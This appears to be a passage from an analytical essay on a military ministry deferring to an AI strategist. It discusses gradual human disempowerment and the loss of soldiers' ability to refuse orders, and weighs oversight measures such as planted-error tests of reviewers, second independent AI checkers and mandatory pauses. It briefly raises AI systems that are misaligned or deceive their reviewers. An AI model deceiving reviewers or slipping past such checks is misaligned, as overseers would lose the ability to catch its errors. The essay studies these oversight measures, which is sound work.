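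States have needed people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the need for an educated workforce and a motivated army gave governments reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Their best existing comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue, so it depends less on its citizens, and they take less part in politics. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because it already had strong institutions.

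The security forces restrain a government in two ways. A government that harms its soldiers and police, or the people they come from, risks a coup, or a revolt that nobody will defend it against. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. AI could weaken both restraints by replacing these people. Good enough AI surveillance might also make protest less effective by letting a state stop unrest before it grows. Kulveit and colleagues point out that rulers may want AI because a system they control does not build a rival power base or object on grounds of conscience.

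This further danger exists even if the AI strategist is perfectly loyal to the ministry, whereas the argument from repetition relied on a misaligned one. If the government orders human planners to plan an attack on protesters, they can refuse, resign or tell a newspaper. If the staff no longer plan, the country loses that check as well as its ability to fall back on human planning.

A planning staff is only a small part of the check, though, because a government still needs soldiers to carry out its plans. Deferring to an AI system on planning removes much less of that check if people still do the fighting. A ministry should therefore be more cautious about an AI strategist if it is also replacing its soldiers with unmanned weapons.

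Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, puts a similar idea into mathematical form. In the model, people and AI systems divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it keeps if people stop supporting it. People need a share x̄ of the resources to provide that support, and a share x_h to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI does not care about people, a division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only if

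θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in people's hands, so that people need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before. If supporting the AI takes a fifth of the resources, both sides can gain from a deal as long as the AI's independence is below 80%. Above that level, people stay as well off as before only if they can impose large losses on the AI or it cares about them.

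If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the argument applies instead to the people who control it. A government with an automated army would then be the strong party and its citizens the weak one. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that people's leverage shrinks as AI improves. The model does show why being useful today does not guarantee people good treatment later.

### Would aligned AI prevent this?

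Critics reply that people could use aligned AI to protect themselves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misalignment or end with a few people holding all the power. If AI were aligned, the leaders of the main states and companies would have truthful advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and there are few enough of these leaders to agree on a response. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

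In a reply below the essay, one of the paper's co-authors asks whom the government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they serve the state as an institution, its leaders could become figureheads, much as British officials do many things in the king's name without asking him. If they serve the president personally, the country is moving towards dictatorship. Another commenter objects that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown. That is a fair objection to the comparison, but it does not answer the co-author's question.

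This disagreement matters less for the duty to defer than it seems, because both sides accept that ordinary citizens could lose most of their influence once the state no longer needs their work. It would be a grave loss if a handful of people had an army that never refused orders, even if they fully controlled it.

The essay also includes an argument for handing over decisions. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so if AI were aligned, it might be a grave mistake not to hand control to it. This argument applies the duty to defer to a whole society, so it requires stronger evidence. Herrmann and colleagues showed that willingness to hand over every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. The essay's argument applies only when there is strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned, and people could gather that evidence only if they still had the means to check.

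In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, some commenters argue that it would be enough for each AI system to do what its user wants, because people who disliked where things were heading could ask for advice and act on it. Another commenter doubts this, because someone may prefer not to hear bad news, and an AI that respects that preference will not make the person wiser. CNN's account of Minab suggests that even an accurate warning may do no good.

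Another criticism is that present institutions serve people less well than the argument assumes. The economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Cowen in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees that institutions often serve people badly and that many dictatorships have survived even though they needed their populations. But he replies that people have been able to change institutions that failed them badly enough, because those institutions could not run without people. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are partly aligned with people's interests now, and that this alignment could be lost. If institutions are less aligned than they think, people have less to lose to AI, but a badly governed country would also be less likely to notice the loss and respond.

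Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out opposition, conflict and people changing their minds, although people have often resisted new technologies or altered how they were used. The partial reversals at sea and in Gaza support this objection. A trend towards deferral may therefore stop well before people lose control.

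How much people can rely on opposition depends on what gives it force. American pressure mattered partly because Israel relies on American support, and strikes work because employers need workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode this kind of leverage. Opposition is therefore a good reason to think people can still change course, but a weaker reason to delay, because it may be less effective later.

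### Competition between states

States will be tempted to defer to AI more because their rivals do. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence to fall behind those that give AI more power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly predicts that states which do not put power first will probably lose influence to those that do. Even if every country would prefer human staffs to keep planning, each might fear being the only one to keep them.

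Kulveit and colleagues therefore think limits on AI influence will mostly be stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and if only some countries adopt one, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Mowshowitz is even more pessimistic and thinks an overseer who knows the AI decides better, and who delays everything by arguing with it, will probably lose the job.

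This overstates the pressure on a ministry in some respects. A rival's better planning matters most when the two sides are evenly matched and much less when one side has far more soldiers and weapons or holds ground that is easy to defend. An army that relies entirely on one AI system also gives its enemy a single target to attack or deceive. Competition can therefore be a reason to keep some human planners.

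*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that cooperation is easier because few states lead in AI and they will deal with each other for years. Each can offer restraint if the others do the same. But the essay also says cooperation might fail because checking that a rival's AI will keep an agreement could require inspecting its training data and code, which the rival could refuse for fear of giving away secrets. For military planning, inspectors might instead check that a rival's staff colleges were open and its officers were taking part in exercises. This would be easier than inspecting software, but it would not reveal whose plans the army used in war.

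### When adding a person makes results worse

Putting a person between the AI system and the action, as many proposals for human control do, can make the results worse. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. Combinations did worst on tasks that involved making a decision, and approving a plan is such a task.

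Later studies of language models had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 members of the public to judge medical scenarios. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 35%, no better than people without them.

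By contrast, the study of 2,100 medical cases that Berz cites found that mixed groups of people and AI systems beat either alone. The study combined answers that people and AI systems had given separately, which suggests that people add more by forming their own view first than by reviewing an AI's recommendation.

In the ministry's example, requiring officers' approval can lead to more deaths. Suppose officers reject 20 of the AI system's 200 plans in a year and use the staff's plans instead. Four of the rejected plans were badly wrong and would each have led to 100 more deaths than the staff's, so rejecting them saves 400 lives. The other 16 would each have saved 40 more lives than the staff's, so rejecting them leads to 640 more deaths. Overall, 240 more people die than if the officers had deferred every time.

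The review could still be worthwhile. If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, reducing its yearly probability by 0.0024 percentage points would save 240 lives a year on average. The experiments are strong evidence that human approval is unlikely to improve ordinary plans. But they measured average accuracy on ordinary tasks, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters or systems that deceive their reviewers, and only weak evidence against keeping people able to detect a misaligned system. An officer with doubts could also ask for a second review before replacing a plan, which would avoid some of the 640 deaths.

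Better explanations from the AI system would help only up to a point. Mitchell and colleagues note that people seldom study explanations closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or sway the reader towards the recommendation. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow and authorise as they happen.

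### Limits on deferral and random samples

A ministry could limit the share of decisions on which its commanders defer. This keeps the staff in practice on real operations, but more people die as a result. Having the staff plan 40 operations a year would lead to about 1,600 more deaths if the ministry chose the operations at random. It would lead to about 400 if the ministry chose the 40 smallest and the AI system's plans would have saved ten more lives in each.

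Choosing small operations would give the staff little practice at large ones, and the same soldiers, such as supply convoy drivers, might bear the risk every year. A lottery would spread the risk more evenly, but more people would die. Either way, the soldiers and civilians in those operations would bear the risk for a benefit that goes mostly to everyone else.

A limit on deferring to AI is hard to keep in a war against an enemy that has none. The enemy can use its best AI planner everywhere, and a government that is losing will probably drop a rule that makes it lose faster. A limit that applied to minor operations would last longer because the government would give up less by keeping it. Limits could also depend on the kind of decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends stricter control of irreversible actions and more trust where people can easily verify the result.

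A random sample of operations planned by people would also give the ministry a fair comparison, like a control group in medicine, but the ministry would learn from it slowly. Suppose the number of deaths typically varies by about 100 from one operation to the next. If the staff planned 20 randomly chosen operations a year, about 800 more people would die than if the AI system had planned them. After a year, the estimate of the AI system's advantage would have a margin of error of about 46 lives per operation, too wide to detect an advantage of 40. After four years and 3,200 additional deaths, the margin would be about 23.

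The ministry could give its staff much of the practice without these deaths by having them record their own decision before they see the AI's, which Mitchell and colleagues call pre-commitment. For a random tenth of operations, the staff could write a full plan first, and the commander could then use whichever plan had the better forecast. The staff would still plan against a real enemy, and there would be a record of where they disagreed with the AI. But this would not show how the rejected plans would have turned out, and the staff might take less care over plans they expected nobody to use.

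This arrangement would still work against an enemy with no such rule, because the army would carry out its best plan every time. Its main drawback is the officers' time it would take, which might be scarce in a long war.

### Exercises and planted errors

Regular exercises without the AI system put nobody in the field at extra risk. They cost money and keep officers from other work, which could indirectly lead to deaths if an army is short of staff. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that institutions should require such practice instead of relying on good intentions, and that rules on human oversight should require proof that people can override the system. The experience of airlines supports making practice mandatory.

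An army has more reason to train this way if its enemy has no such rule, because the enemy may jam, hack or learn to fool the AI system. Exercises are therefore the measure that competing armies are most likely to keep. But Hawley warned that simulation has limits, so exercises may preserve ordinary planning skill better than the ability to recognise a disastrous plan.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* adds that junior staff often learn by doing the simple tasks that AI takes over first. It suggests giving beginners work slightly beyond their current ability and reducing the AI's help as they improve.

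Exercises can also test oversight directly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the AI's output to see whether reviewers catch them. If a ministry planted 40 flawed plans a year and its officers caught 12, it could estimate their catch rate at 30%, with a plausible range of about 18% to 45%. This estimate is imprecise but much better than a guess, which matters because the chance of finding a fault depends heavily on the catch rate. Someone would have to make sure that no planted plan reached the troops. Officers might also learn to spot planted errors and miss real ones, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

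### Second systems and pauses

A second, independent AI system could check the first one's plans as fast as the first one writes them. Few people would die because of the check, since the army could use any plan that passes and people would have to review only the plans on which the two systems disagree. An army facing an enemy would also have little reason to drop the check, because it hardly slows the army down and catches mistakes the enemy might exploit.

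A second system's value depends on whether the two systems make different errors. Suppose each misses 10% of serious faults. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If the second system misses half of the faults the first misses, both miss 5%. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns of a "cognitive monoculture", in which many AI agents depend on a few models or on the same safety training methods and so can all fail together. A ministry should therefore buy its second system from a different developer and give it separate data. Even then, the second system would not keep any officer's skills in practice, and someone would still have to decide which system was right when they disagreed.

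A deliberate pause before approval gives people time to doubt a plan. Mitchell and colleagues suggest requiring explicit checks before consequential steps and asking reviewers what evidence would change their minds. They also recommend that the person who approves an action not benefit from it. This is difficult in an army because commanders want the plan that protects their own soldiers, but an officer from outside the brigade could do the review.

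Whether a pause leads to deaths depends on how fast the situation is changing. People in range of a rocket launcher remain in danger while an attack on it is delayed, whereas waiting an hour before attacking a building usually does little harm and may protect the civilians inside. *Intelligent AI Delegation* likewise recommends more friction when a decision is uncertain or important and very little when it is routine. A military could not keep pausing before every decision against an enemy that acts within minutes, but it could still pause before attacks on fixed targets and before actions that might start a wider war. For instance, the decision to board the Chinese ship would have been no more urgent if the enemy had had faster software.
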